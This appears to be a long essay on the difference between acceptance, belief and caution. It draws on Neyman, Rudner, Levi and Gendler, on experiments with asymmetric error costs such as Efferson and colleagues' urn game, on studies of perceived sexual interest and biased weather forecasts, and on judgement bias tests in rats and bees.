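Statisticians and philosophers of science had debated a similar distinction decades earlier. Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of hypothesis testing with Egon Pearson, wrote in a 1950 textbook that accepting a hypothesis means only deciding to take one action instead of another, and does not mean that anyone believes the hypothesis. Suppose a factory tests 50 bulbs from each batch and ships the batch if no more than two are faulty. The rule limits how often the factory will ship bad batches in the long run. An inspector who has heard that the machine broke down on Tuesday may follow the rule and ship Tuesday's batch while believing it is bad.

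In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to consider the consequences of error even when they are only doing science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. If wrongly accepting a hypothesis is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold for accepting it is a probability of 0.999.

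Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and let other people decide what to do. The hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus matters to more than one decision, and a probability high enough for giving the vaccine to animals may be too low for giving it to children. So the scientist has no single level of risk to use in deciding whether to accept the hypothesis.

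Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who says a hypothesis has a probability of 0.99 is accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is 0.99. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief does not require accepting any claim about that degree. This answer works well for the scientist's state of mind but is less convincing for what she publishes. To publish a figure of 0.99, she must decide which data and assumptions to rely on, and the consequences of a mistake could affect those decisions.

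In 1960 Isaac Levi rejected the assumption that accepting a hypothesis means acting on it. A scientist can believe that a drug is safe and still refuse to give it to patients because a mistake would be too harmful. Levi used "accept" to mean this kind of belief, almost the opposite of Bratman's usage. In *Gambling with Truth* (1967) he added that someone who wanted only to avoid error would never believe anything beyond her evidence. Inquirers also want information, so they risk some errors to get it.

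Levi expressed this as a rule. For a yes-or-no question, an inquirer rejects an answer if its probability is below *q*/2, where *q* is between 0 and 1 and is higher for bolder inquirers. If *q* is 0.4, she rejects "yes" when its probability is below 0.2, rejects "no" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, and otherwise suspends judgement. The value of *q* depends on how much she wants information compared with avoiding error, not on who might be hurt. With the same *q*, a pedestrian who gives a 0.01 probability to a car coming believes that the road is empty, but she still looks because acting on that belief could kill her.

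### Reacting against one's own belief

Unlike the builder's assumptions, people's reactions are often involuntary. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler 2008) opens with the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, about 4,000 feet above the floor. Gendler thinks visitors surely believe that it will hold, because otherwise nobody would willingly step onto it. She treats a visitor's trembling there as an example of alief.

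Her explanation is that the sight of the drop automatically produces fear and an urge to get back to solid ground. She thinks humans share such states with other animals. She also discusses an experiment by Paul Rozin and colleagues in which people watched sugar being poured into two bottles. They chose which bottle to label "sugar" and which to label "sodium cyanide", and were then reluctant to eat from the one labelled "sodium cyanide". They had seen where the sugar came from, so it is hard to suppose they believed it was poisonous.

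The visitor's decision to step onto the glass is better evidence of what she believes than her trembling is. If the walkway broke she would die, so unless she is reckless she must think a break extremely unlikely. Someone who refuses to step onto it is harder to interpret, since she may have the same alief, doubt the engineering, or see no reason to take even a tiny risk for a view. If she doubts the engineering, a convincing safety report should change her mind, but it might do little to stop the trembling of a visitor who already believes the walkway is safe.

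Not everyone agrees that an alief always accompanies a contrary belief. Albahari (2014) accepts that alief is a real kind of state but thinks it explains less than Gendler claims. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, treats such cases as he treats that of the professor Juliet. He describes in more detail how the person is disposed to act, think and feel, without attributing the belief or denying it. This seems right for a visitor who insists the walkway is safe but creeps along the edge and won't let her children on it. It is less persuasive for one who walks out to the middle, trembling, and asks a friend to take her photograph.

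### Having no view

Acceptance and alief need not involve agnosticism, since the builder and the trembling visitor can both have definite opinions. Jane Friedman argued in "Suspended Judgment" (2013) that agnosticism is an attitude of its own, not just a lack of belief. Someone who has never heard of a question believes neither answer, but she has not suspended judgement about it. Even someone who has thought about the question may not have suspended judgement, because she may have been distracted before she reached any attitude towards it. In later work, Friedman connects suspended judgement with inquiry, so that a person who suspends judgement treats the question as open.

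The weaker kind of agnosticism requires only that an agent believe neither a claim nor its negation, while the stronger kind also requires that the agent treat the question as open. McKay and Dennett's omnivore needs only the weaker kind, because it can avoid a food without ever wondering whether the food is poisonous. To show the stronger kind, an animal or person would have to do something that shows they treat the question as open, such as looking for evidence or declining to answer when given the chance.

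A forced bet gives her no such chance, so an observer could let her decline for a price. Suppose Leah counts birds for a survey, and the form asks whether a distant bird is a hawk. She can answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". A wrong answer of either kind costs her an hour of checking, and "unsure" costs her 12 minutes. Counting an error as 1, declining has a cost *d* of 0.2. If her credence that the bird is a hawk is *p*, her expected costs are:

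- 1 − *p* for "yes";
- *p* for "no";
- *d* for "unsure".

Answering "yes" is better than declining when her credence *p* is above 1 − *d*, and answering "no" is better when *p* is below *d*. She should therefore decline when *p* is between *d* and 1 − *d*, which is possible only if *d* is below one half. If *d* is 0.2, for example, she should decline when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8.

| Credence that it is a hawk | Expected cost of "yes" | Expected cost of "no" | Cost of "unsure" | Best choice |
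|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | "no" |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | "unsure" |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | "unsure" |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | "yes" |

Levi's rule gives the same range when *q* is 0.4, but his cut-offs determine what an inquirer believes, while these determine only what Leah should write on the form. At a credence of 0.7, she would answer "yes" if she had to choose, as in the life bet, and "unsure" if she could decline. An observer can also vary how much time she loses by answering "unsure". If she answers "unsure" when she loses 12 minutes by it but "yes" when she would lose 24, her credence is between 0.6 and 0.8.

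The test works only if the two errors are equally bad. Suppose that she now loses nine hours if she misses a hawk, and everything else stays the same. If her credence that the bird is a hawk is 0.05, she expects to lose 27 minutes by answering "no", 57 by answering "yes" and 12 by answering "unsure". She should answer "unsure" even though she is nearly certain that the bird is not a hawk. An observer who ignored the difference between the errors would wrongly conclude from her cautious answer that she was undecided.

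Even when the errors are equally bad, declining does not show whether someone has suspended judgement or has a middling credence. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads. Someone who has no idea whether the coin is fair might have the same credence, and both should decline. Offering to sell them the answer would not distinguish them either, because anyone who would otherwise decline should pay up to *d* for it, whatever her reason for being unsure.

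Showing them some earlier tosses could reveal a difference. Ten heads in a row should make the second person expect another head, but should hardly affect the first. Yet credences alone can describe this difference too, since the two people differ in how likely they think another head is after a run of heads. Someone who thinks that suspended judgement is only a pattern of credences can therefore accept all these results.

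Friedman denies that any particular range of credences amounts to suspended judgement. Suppose Leah has no evidence about ten unrelated claims and gives each a credence of one half. Her credence that all ten are true should then be 1 in 1,024. Friedman argues that a person can reasonably be agnostic about a combined claim like this as well as about its parts. If that is right, the test will miss Leah's agnosticism, because with *d* at 0.2 she should answer "no" when asked whether all ten are true. Others would say she should instead believe that at least one of the claims is false.

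Researchers have given animals and language models similar chances to decline a task. What the animals and models choose can show that they respond to uncertainty, but it doesn't settle whether acting as if something is true amounts to believing it.

### Accepting something everywhere

The examples so far mostly distinguish acceptance from belief by comparing what a person does in different situations. The builder bets on a lower total than he budgets for, and the judge acquits a man she would not trust with her money. Suppose instead that a driver acts in every way as if a car were coming round the next bend. She slows down, bets on the car at any odds, warns her passengers, and is astonished to find the road empty. An interpretationist will say that she believes a car is coming, whether or not she first decided to assume it.

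Frankish largely concedes the point. He says that if a person's practical reasons are so strong that she never lets the truth alone decide the matter, her attitude is "functionally equivalent to belief". Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* supports the same conclusion, because the driver has both the feelings and the habits of action that people associate with the belief. Pascal Engel, in *Believing, Accepting, and Holding True*, distinguishes acceptance from belief but holds that acceptance is a kind of belief because it rests on belief.

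A defender of the distinction could answer that the driver can stop assuming that a car is coming, whereas she could not stop believing it at will. If so, there is some situation in which she would stop assuming it, perhaps one in which a large prize depended on guessing correctly. Her dispositions would then differ from a believer's, and the interpretationist could recognise the difference too. If she would not stop in any situation, it is unclear in what sense she can stop. Cohen could still insist that she does not feel that a car is coming, but her astonishment at the empty road is evidence that she does.

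The two sides therefore disagree more about how to classify a state that began as a choice than about behaviour. Blaise Pascal urged people who doubted Catholic doctrine to live as if it were true, and expected them to come to believe it. A doubter who took his advice might at first pray in church and reason like an unbeliever at home. If he later relied on the doctrine everywhere, an interpretationist would say he had come to believe it, even if he could not tell when this happened.

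## Experiments that try to separate biased belief from caution in people

The gardeners' neighbour could not change the damage frost did, but an experimenter can set the cost of each error. If people choose differently when only the costs change, their thresholds have probably moved. If the costs and the evidence stay the same but people choose differently when, say, the instructions are reworded, their beliefs may have changed. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, used this reasoning to ask whether people's errors come from the costs they face now or from biases that evolved to suit the costs their ancestors faced.

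### A model with two places for error

The researchers began with a model in which a woman wants to know whether there are snakes in a wood. She starts with some credence that there are, sees a shape in the undergrowth, and takes it as evidence for or against snakes. She updates her credence by Bayes' rule and then decides whether to tread carefully. The harm from being careless when there are snakes, or careful when there are none, affects only this decision.

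A cognitive bias acts earlier, when she reads the sign. She thinks her signs are right with probability *q*, but if the wood has no snakes, they are right only with probability *q* − α, where α measures the bias. She does not know that she misreads them, so she treats her false alarms as ordinary evidence.

Unequal costs lower the credence she needs before she treads carefully, whether or not that credence is distorted. The bias is less reliable at producing false beliefs. In a supplement to the paper, Efferson and colleagues prove that if there are no snakes, her credence *p* that there are will rise on average with the next piece of evidence if and only if

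*p* < α / (2*q* − 1).

This is because a credence rises on average when alarming signs come more often than the person expects. Suppose she thinks her signs are right 90 per cent of the time but they are right only 80 per cent of the time, so *q* is 0.9 and α is 0.1. One sign in five is a false alarm. If her credence is 0.5, she expects half of her signs to be alarming, so she sees fewer alarms than she expects and is reassured. She sees more than she expects only if her credence is below 1/8. But if *q* is 0.6 and α is at least 0.2, at least 60 per cent of her signs are alarming. She would expect fewer than that even if she were nearly certain there were snakes, so her credence rises on average whatever it was.

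Efferson and colleagues conclude that a weak bias stops beliefs from getting arbitrarily close to the truth, and that only a strong one consistently drives them away from it. The first conclusion may be too pessimistic for someone who keeps looking at the same wood, because the condition concerns the average effect of a single sign. After 100 signs, 20 of them false alarms, the 80 reassuring ones would leave almost no doubt in a Bayesian who trusted every sign.

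In the model, each person gets one sign and learns the rest by watching what others do. The researchers simulated sequences of 201 such people. The most informative runs were those with no danger. Belief in the danger could grow steadily along the sequence when the bias was strong enough to make nine signs in ten alarming. When the simulated people had no bias but one kind of error was worse than the other, many could take the precaution while thinking the danger unlikely.

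### Red urns and blue urns

The experiment, at the University of Zurich, had the same structure. In each round, a participant acting as monitor rolled a die out of sight of the others to select an urn, which was red if she rolled a 1 or a 2 and blue otherwise. The others, usually 34 of them, took turns to guess its colour. Before guessing, each saw a private signal that was right 60 per cent of the time. Altogether 670 people took part in 20 sessions of five rounds each, and they made 3,365 guesses. They gained or lost Swiss francs under one of two payment schemes:

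| Guess and true colour | Equal costs | Unequal costs |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses red, urn is red | +3 | +6 |
| Guesses blue, urn is red | −3 | −6 |
| Guesses red, urn is blue | −3 | −3 |
| Guesses blue, urn is blue | +3 | +3 |

Under the unequal scheme, wrongly guessing blue left a participant 12 francs worse off than a correct guess would have, while wrongly guessing red left her 6 francs worse off. The probability threshold for guessing red was therefore one third, compared with one half under the equal scheme. A Bayesian would give the red urn a probability of 0.43 after a red signal and 0.25 after a blue one. If she went by her own signal and wanted to earn as much as possible, she would never guess red under the equal scheme. Under the unequal scheme, she would guess red after every red signal, or about 47 per cent of the time.

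Participants guessed red 16.9 per cent of the time under equal costs and 58.8 per cent under unequal costs, although the payments gave them no reason to think the urn was red. The question on the screen, "What do you think, which urn was selected?", sounds like a request for an opinion, but many participants presumably answered "red" while thinking blue was more likely.

The figure of 58.8 per cent is also higher than 47. One possible reason is that a wrong guess of blue could lose a participant 6 francs and a wrong guess of red only 3. Anyone who particularly disliked large losses therefore had a further reason to guess red. Even in this simple game, the experimenters did not control how much participants minded losing money.

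In some sessions, participants could also see everyone's earlier guesses. When costs were unequal, seeing them made the guesses within a group more alike, with some groups tending towards red and others towards blue. A few misleading signals early in a round could therefore lead most of a group to make the same error, even if its members read the evidence without bias.

### Looking for hidden agents

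The experiment also tested a proposed bias called hyperactive agency detection, in which people too readily attribute events to unseen agents, such as enemies, ghosts or gods. Defenders of the hypothesis reason that overlooking a hidden enemy would usually have harmed our ancestors more than imagining one. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie proposed an early version of it as part of a theory of religion, and the psychologist Justin Barrett developed it further.

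For some participants, the instructions described the payments for the red urn as the actions of an agent. Instead of "Your income rises by 3 CHF", they read "We will reward you with an increase of 3 CHF", and they were threatened with punishment for wrong guesses. The payments for the blue urn kept the neutral wording. The wording changed neither the odds nor the payments, but if the thought of an agent activated the bias, participants should have guessed red more often. The agent wording had no detectable effect on their choices.

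This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. Efferson and colleagues acknowledge that a few words about reward and punishment may not have activated the bias, or not strongly enough to show. Everyone in a session read the same wording, so the comparison depends on 20 sessions rather than thousands of independent guesses. But the experiment could detect at least some changes in belief, because participants guessed red considerably more often after a red signal than after a blue one.

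A positive result would also have been hard to interpret. Efferson and his co-authors expected the wording to make people want to appease the unseen agents. A participant might have guessed red to appease them either because she thought the red urn more likely or because punishment feels worse to her than an ordinary loss of the same sum. In the second case, the wording would have lowered her threshold for guessing red without changing her belief.

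Other tests have had mixed results. Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019) looked for the bias in threatening situations and, as Efferson and colleagues report, also found no positive evidence. An earlier experiment by Michiel van Elk (2013) gave the hypothesis more support. He showed people displays of moving dots, some of which traced the movements of a walking person, and asked whether a person was there. When there was none, believers in the paranormal answered "yes" more often than sceptics. Traditional religious belief made no such difference, although the hypothesis began as an explanation of religion. It is also unclear whether the believers saw a walker in the dots or were just more willing to say "yes" when unsure.

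### Seeing something or only saying so

The Müller-Lyer simulation by Witt and colleagues showed that a change in the signal detection measure c can come from perception alone. They found several researchers who had relied on c and d′ to distinguish effects on perception from effects on decisions. In one experiment, people watched two objects move towards each other on a screen and judged whether they bounced off or passed through each other. A sound at the moment the objects met made people answer "bounced" more often. Because the sound changed c and not d′, the experimenters concluded that it had affected people's decisions, and they reported no sign that it had affected perception. Witt and her co-authors reply that the results would have been the same if the sound had made both kinds of display look more like a bounce.

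Two beeps can make one flash look like two. Researchers had compared trials with two beeps to silent trials, found a lower d′ with the beeps, and concluded that the illusion was perceptual. Witt and her co-authors instead compared two beeps with one beep, and found that d′ was nearly the same (about 0.73 and 0.83) while c differed greatly (about 2.08 and −1.24). If d′ measured perception and c measured decisions, the illusion would be perceptual by the first comparison and decisional by the second.

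Witt and colleagues make an exception for experiments in which some trials contain no signal at all, because a perceptual bias can then alter only how the signal looks. Such a bias changes d′, so a change in c can count as a change in policy. The exception does not apply to van Elk's displays, because those without a walker still contained moving dots, and a believer might have seen a walker in them.

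A stable measure can be misleading too. *Decision noise* (2008) extends signal detection theory to show that if people apply their criterion inconsistently, the inconsistency can hide a real shift in the criterion.

Witt and her co-authors recommend designs that make decision biases less likely, along with brain imaging and indirect or action-based measures. For example, a person's reach towards a line might give a second indication, besides her answer, of how long it looks to her. If the illusion affected both her reach and her answer, a policy for answering would be a less likely explanation. If it affected only her answer, the result would be harder to interpret, because she might use different visual information for reaching.

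### Men's judgements of women's interest

The same difficulty arises in a long dispute about whether men overestimate women's sexual interest, as Haselton and Buss (2000) claimed in *Error Management Theory*. According to Perilloux (2015), men in that study rated the sexual intent behind a woman's behaviour on a date higher than women rated it for the same behaviour. The gap disappeared when men judged how a sister behaved on a date with someone else. Error management theory would predict this, because a man has no chance of his own to miss in that case.

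But the gap could also arise because women understate their sexual intentions, which nobody can measure directly. Carin Perilloux and Robert Kurzban examined this possibility in *Do Men Overperceive Women's Sexual Interest?* (2015). Their first study found the usual gap. In the second, men kept to their ratings even when they had an incentive to tell the truth, and in the third, women said that other women understate their sexual intentions. Kurzban told Medical Xpress (2014) that women's answers changed while men's were stable, and that the simplest explanation was that men are pretty accurate. He and Perilloux suggest that men may manage errors through biased behaviour rather than biased beliefs.

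The second study is good evidence that the ratings were sincere, since a man who had been exaggerating would have had a reason to stop. But a man who sincerely overestimated women's interest would also have kept to his ratings, so the study is not evidence that they were correct. The third study addresses accuracy, but women's judgments of other women could be wrong.

Damian Murray and colleagues, including Haselton, replied in 2017 with a preregistered study. Chicago Policy Review's *Sexual Adaptation and Miscommunication in the Age of #MeToo* describes their worry about the order of Perilloux and Kurzban's questions. Women had been asked how likely they would be to *say* that they wanted sex after behaving in a certain way, and then how likely they would be to *want* it. A woman might have taken the second question as a hint that her answer should be different. Murray and colleagues therefore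 asked 414 American women both questions, reversing the order for half of them. The order affected the answers, and according to their paper's title, men do overestimate women's intent. The result removes one reason for thinking that women understate their intentions, but it doesn't show that their statements are accurate.

Men may overestimate women's sexual intentions, and women may also underreport them. Isabelle Engeler and Priya Raghubir found both effects in three experiments, according to NYU Stern.

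Speed-dating studies have the advantage that people judge someone they have just met. In *The Misperception of Sexual Interest*, with 199 participants, Perilloux, Judith Easton and Buss found that men who rated themselves more attractive, or who were more inclined towards short-term relationships, were more likely to overestimate women's interest, while women underestimated men's interest. Lee and colleagues saw the same sex difference among 1,226 speed-daters in *Sex Differences in Misperceptions of Sexual Interest* (2020), but they reported that it could be explained by people's attitudes to casual sex and by men projecting their own interest onto women.

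A man might simply assume that others feel as he does, and this projection could produce false beliefs without managing any errors. But the finding could also fit error management theory. A man who is not attracted to a woman loses nothing by missing her interest, so the theory might predict a bias only in men who are attracted. For this reason, *The Role of Emotion Projection, Sexual Desire, and Self-Rated Attractiveness*, a later speed-dating study, proposes adding the man's own interest to the theory. Its participants of both sexes overestimated attraction more when they were attracted themselves, and the effect was stronger in men.

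Jordann Brandner, Jadyn Pohlman and Gary Brase used signal detection methods and found that men did not tend to overestimate sexual interest. Dolan (2021), in *New psychology research suggests sexual perception is more nuanced than previously thought*, reports that 85 people in one study and 271 in another read short descriptions of behaviour and judged how much sexual interest the behaviour showed. Some descriptions in the second study were deliberately ambiguous, such as a woman who smiles often but does not answer. Both sexes tended to underestimate the interest.

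The researchers blame the older finding partly on subtracting the true level of interest from each sex's estimate and then comparing the results. Suppose the true level is 10, men estimate 9 and women estimate 7. The men score −1 and the women score −3. The men's higher score can look like overestimation, although they also underestimated and were closer to the truth than the women.

Brandner acknowledges that written descriptions leave out tone of voice and body language. Signal detection also cannot distinguish a man who sees more interest from one who is merely readier to report it. Overall, the evidence gives more reason to doubt that all men share a general bias than to say whether the men who have one are biased in what they perceive or in what they report.

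### Forecasts with unequal costs

Researchers cannot avoid these problems just by asking people what they think, because saying something is also an act, and one mistaken statement may do more harm than the opposite mistake. In *“Utilizing” Signal Detection Theory*, Lynn and Barrett (2014) give reporting a symptom to a doctor as an example of a decision made under uncertainty in which the wrong response is harmful. A patient may mention a mild pain while thinking it is probably nothing.

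Even a statement of probability can be cautious. In a 2008 paper, Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim compared The Weather Channel's rain forecasts with 14 months of actual weather. When the channel gave a 20 per cent chance of rain, it rained only about 5 per cent of the time. Someone who assumed that the forecasts matched the forecasters' beliefs would conclude that the forecasters greatly overestimated small chances of rain.

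But viewers complain more about a ruined picnic than about an umbrella they did not need. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver reports that a scientist at the channel admitted this and said they would probably be in trouble if their rain forecasts were unbiased. The forecasters apparently knew that rain was less likely than they announced. Comparing the forecasts with the weather could not have shown this on its own, because forecasters who sincerely overestimated the chance of rain could have issued the same numbers.

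Economic forecasts raise a similar question. An official whose forecasts of the budget deficit are usually too high may be too pessimistic, or she may just be cautious. Suppose each billion by which a forecast is too low does three times as much harm as each billion by which it is too high. She should then publish a figure that she thinks the deficit has only a one in four chance of exceeding. Her forecasts will be too high about three years in four, even if her beliefs fit the evidence perfectly.

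In 2005 the economists Graham Elliott, Ivana Komunjer and Allan Timmermann showed how to work backwards from the errors in a series of forecasts. They estimate how much worse the forecaster would have to consider an error in one direction than an equal error in the other for the forecasts to be rational, and then test whether that ratio is enough to explain the errors. If the official's forecasts are too high three years in four, the ratio is three to one, and they should be too high about that often after both strong and weak growth. If they are too high nine times in ten after strong growth but only six times in ten after weak growth, a fixed ratio cannot explain the errors, and she has failed to make full use of what she knew about growth.

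Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann applied the method to International Monetary Fund and OECD forecasts of budget deficits in the G7 countries. They found that allowing for forecasters who mind overestimates more than underestimates, or the reverse, could significantly change whether the forecasts passed a test of rationality. Passing does not prove that a forecaster's beliefs are accurate, because the method works out how much she minds each error by assuming that she is rational. An official who minded both errors equally but whose expectation of the deficit was always a few billion too high could also pass, provided that deficits were about equally hard to predict every year.

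### Measuring the credence separately

An experiment can do better by measuring credence and caution separately in the same people. In the urn game, researchers could find each participant's credence after her signal by offering her choices between a prize and a lottery, like those that would reveal the pedestrian's credence in a passing car. They already know what her credence should be, because they set the odds of the die and the accuracy of the signal.

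Suppose the wording about reward and punishment made people guess red more often. If their credences after a red signal rose from 0.43 to 0.55, the wording would have distorted their beliefs, and they should also guess red under equal costs. If their credences stayed at 0.43, the wording would more probably have changed how much they minded losing. The choices between the prize and the lottery would need neutral wording throughout, because a participant might value a "reward" from an agent more than the same money from a machine.

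When researchers do not know the correct credence, Efferson and colleagues suggest comparing two situations in which people have equally useful information. For instance, a sequence in which 70 per cent of results repeat the one before is as predictable as one in which 70 per cent differ from it. If every correct guess earns the same amount and people still predict the first sequence better, unequal payments cannot be the reason. Efferson and colleagues also advise testing people whose beliefs start out close to accurate, because in their model even a weak bias should on average push such beliefs away from the truth.

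Sexual interest is harder to study this way because researchers cannot use a die to determine whether a woman is interested. They could ask a man to predict, after a real speed date, whether she will agree to see him again, and use small bets to measure his credence. They could then vary how embarrassing rejection would be by telling him that only he will learn her answer, or that everyone in the room will. A man whose predictions are generally accurate may still ask out a woman he thinks has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing if nobody else will know. If women agree only one time in ten when he gives them a 40 per cent chance, his belief is biased, whether or not he asks them out. The men would have to bet on women they had just met and might want to see again, because the study with sisters suggests that this bias may be absent when a man has nothing to gain.

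## What cautious behaviour shows about animals

To test whether a man believes a woman will agree to see him again, researchers can ask him to bet on it. They cannot explain a bet to an animal, so they have to train it, change its situation and watch what it does. Some philosophers doubt that this could show what an animal believes, or even that it has beliefs.

In "Rational Animals" (1982), Donald Davidson discusses a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog barks up the oak. An onlooker would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. Nothing the dog does seems to show whether it believes that the cat went up the oldest tree. Davidson adds that nobody can have beliefs about trees without many general beliefs about them, such as that they grow and need water, and barking is poor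 evidence of those.

Davidson also argues that a creature has beliefs only if it understands that a belief can be false. When someone reaches for a coin in her pocket and finds none, she is surprised because she realises that she was wrong. He thinks that realising this requires the concept of belief, and that only creatures with language have that concept.

Stephen Stich raised a related doubt in "Do Animals Have Beliefs?" (1979). A dog may dig where it buried a bone, but it does not know that bones are parts of skeletons. Stich argued that no English sentence exactly expresses what the dog believes, because people understand the word "bone" through many beliefs the dog lacks. By that standard, he goes too far in his later story about the omnivore when he describes the animal as believing that a food is poisonous.

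Dennett thinks this demands too much precision. In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), he remarks that English may have no word for what a dog takes a steak to be, and that nobody should expect a dog's brain to sort things as a dictionary does. He thinks a rough description is good enough if it predicts what the dog will do. Later defenders of animal belief, such as the philosopher Colin Allen, add that researchers can improve the description by testing which differences matter to the animal.

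Suppose an omnivore refuses a berry. If it also keeps its young away from it, "harmful to eat" describes its state fairly well. If it lets them eat as many as they like, a rule about its own diet would explain its behaviour just as well. Tests of this kind will never show whether a dog thinks of an oak as the oldest tree in sight, but they can show whether it expects to find a cat there. Davidson's argument about error is harder to answer, because answering it requires evidence that an animal can treat its own belief as possibly wrong.

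### Whether an animal can believe that a danger might be present

McKay and Dennett say that a pedestrian who looks before crossing believes that a car *might* be coming. If wary animals have beliefs of this kind, they must be able to represent something as merely possible. Leahy and Carey (2020) suggest in *The Acquisition of Modal Concepts* that animals cannot do this, and that children cannot until about age four.

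Leahy and Carey distinguish two ways of dealing with possibilities. A creature with modal representations can mark a situation as merely possible, as English speakers do with "might", and keep several incompatible possibilities in mind. A creature with only minimal representations imagines one outcome and takes it for fact, then imagines another if the first turns out to be wrong. A young chimpanzee could find its mother this way, by going where it guesses she is and guessing again if she is not there. If its guesses reflected how often it had found her in each place, it would act in line with the probabilities without representing any place as one where she might be.

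If Leahy and Carey are right, a wary animal doesn't believe "there might be a snake". It could still follow a cautious rule. It could also have something like a credence, if its past encounters make it more or less ready to flee.

Their account does not show that caution works through false beliefs. A creature that imagines a snake in the grass and takes it for fact does wrongly believe that a snake is there. But if it guesses in proportion to the odds, and a shape has a 2 per cent chance of being a snake, it will guess "snake" one time in fifty and stay put the other forty-nine. An animal that jumps every time must either guess "snake" far more often than its evidence supports, which would be a biased belief, or jump without settling what the shape is, which would be a cautious policy.

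### Expecting less or fearing more

In 2004 Emma Harding, Elizabeth Paul and Michael Mendl introduced a test that seems to reveal what an animal expects. They taught rats to press a lever for food at one tone and to leave it alone at another, when pressing set off an unpleasant noise. They then played tones pitched between the two. Rats that had been living in unpredictable conditions were slower and less likely to press at tones close to the one for food. Researchers now call such results "pessimistic" judgement biases and use them to study animals' moods.

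A rat may not press the lever for several reasons. Suppose it thinks an intermediate tone is equally likely to mean food or noise, and values the food at 2 units and the noise at −1. Pressing has an expected gain of 1 and an expected loss of 0.5, so the rat should press. Stress could lower its credence in food to 0.3, which makes the expected gain 0.6 and the expected loss 0.7. It could also leave the credence at 0.5 but make the noise three times as unpleasant, or reduce the rat's appetite so that the food is worth only 0.8. In each case the rat should not press, but only in the first does it think food is less likely than before.

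Experiments on insects had similar problems. In 2011 Melissa Bateson and colleagues shook honeybees and found that they responded less to mixtures of a rewarded odour and one they had learned to avoid. But the shaken bees also responded less to the avoided odour on its own, so they may simply have become better at telling the odours apart. In 2016 another team gave bumblebees an unexpected drop of sugar solution, after which they flew faster towards colours between a rewarded colour and an unrewarded one. Baracchi, Lihoreau and Giurfa point out in *Do Insects Have Emotions?* (2017) that earlier researchers might have called this an increase in appetite.

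Strang and Muth (2023), in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, also gave bumblebees a treat but tested a wider range of colours. The bees became more likely to visit the ambiguous colours and less likely to visit a colour on the far side of the rewarded one. A general rise in optimism would not explain this, since a more optimistic bee should be more likely to visit both. Strang and Muth suggest that the treat shifted the whole curve relating colour to response.

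Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024), in *Physically stressed bees expect less reward*, tried to rule out several of these explanations by using two rewards of different sizes and no punishment. They trained 48 bumblebees to enter one chamber when a screen was, say, blue and another when it was green. The correct chamber held a 50 per cent sugar solution for one colour and a 30 per cent one for the other, and the wrong chamber held water. Before each test, they shook 16 of the bees for a minute, trapped another 16 briefly under a sponge and left the rest alone. They then showed the bees the two trained colours and three in between.

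Stressed bees chose the high-reward chamber less often than untouched bees when the colour was ambiguous. On a scale from 1 (the high-reward colour) to 5 (the low-reward colour), untouched bees were equally likely to enter either chamber at 3.38, shaken bees at 2.55 and trapped bees at 2.68. Every bee made a choice on every test, so a loss of interest could not explain the results. In separate tests, stressed and unstressed bees did not differ significantly in how fast they drank.

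In the signal detection model that Procenko and colleagues fitted to these choices, the switching point depends on the weight of each reward, which is how likely the bee thinks the reward is multiplied by how much better than water it would be. The unstressed bees gave the high reward 3.6 times as much weight as the low one. They may have judged both equally likely and found the stronger solution 3.6 times as valuable. The shaken bees gave the low reward 4.6 times as much weight as the high one. If shaking had not changed how likely they thought each reward was, they would have to prefer the weaker solution, which is implausible. Procenko and colleagues conclude that stressed bees thought high rewards less likely.

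The bees' choices determine only the product of probability and value, as in the case of the woman whose house the sea may destroy. If the shaken bees still found the stronger solution 3.6 times as valuable as the weaker one, they behaved as though the high reward had a 6 per cent chance. If stress had made the two solutions equally valuable to them, the figure would be 18 per cent. Both figures are surprisingly low, given that the two rewards came up equally often in refresher trials between tests. Procenko and colleagues suggest that the bees may have seen intermediate colours less clearly than the trained ones, in which case a smaller change in expectation would be enough to explain their choices.

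They also fitted a model of how evidence builds up before a choice. If stressed bees simply expected fewer high rewards from the start, they might begin closer to the low-reward choice. In the best-fitting version, all the bees began at the same point, slightly towards the high reward. Unstressed bees then treated the middle colour as weak evidence of a high reward, while stressed bees treated it as weak evidence of a low one. In this respect, the stressed bees were more like Omar, who mistook the wind for an engine, than Ruth, who overestimated the traffic. The comparison is tentative because there were too few trials for the model to fit the bees' response times well. The experimenter also knew which bees had been stressed.

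The trapped bees were more pessimistic than the unstressed ones but chose faster. In the 2016 study, faster flights had counted as a sign of optimism, so speed alone seems a poor measure of what a bee expects. The new design has no punishment, which makes it better evidence about expectation but means that it does not test caution. It therefore does not settle whether the honeybees held back because they expected less or because they minded the bad outcome more.

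### Declining a hard trial

Animals can show uncertainty more directly if they can decline a task, as Leah could by answering "unsure" on her survey form. In a typical experiment that Leahy and Carey describe, an animal has to wait a minute after an error but only 20 seconds if it skips the trial. If it cared only about waiting, it should skip whenever it thought the chance of an error was above one third. Individuals of many species skip hard trials and attempt easy ones.

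But an animal could learn to do this without thinking about its own uncertainty. It might notice that a long wait often follows a blurred picture or its own hesitation, and skip the trial when it notices either. Leahy and Carey support this explanation with evidence that animals and people gamble more in matching games when the pictures are larger or have higher contrast, even when this doesn't affect their accuracy. On this explanation, the animal lacks a concept of uncertainty, but it could still have a low credence in its answer, since hesitation can be good evidence of a mistake.

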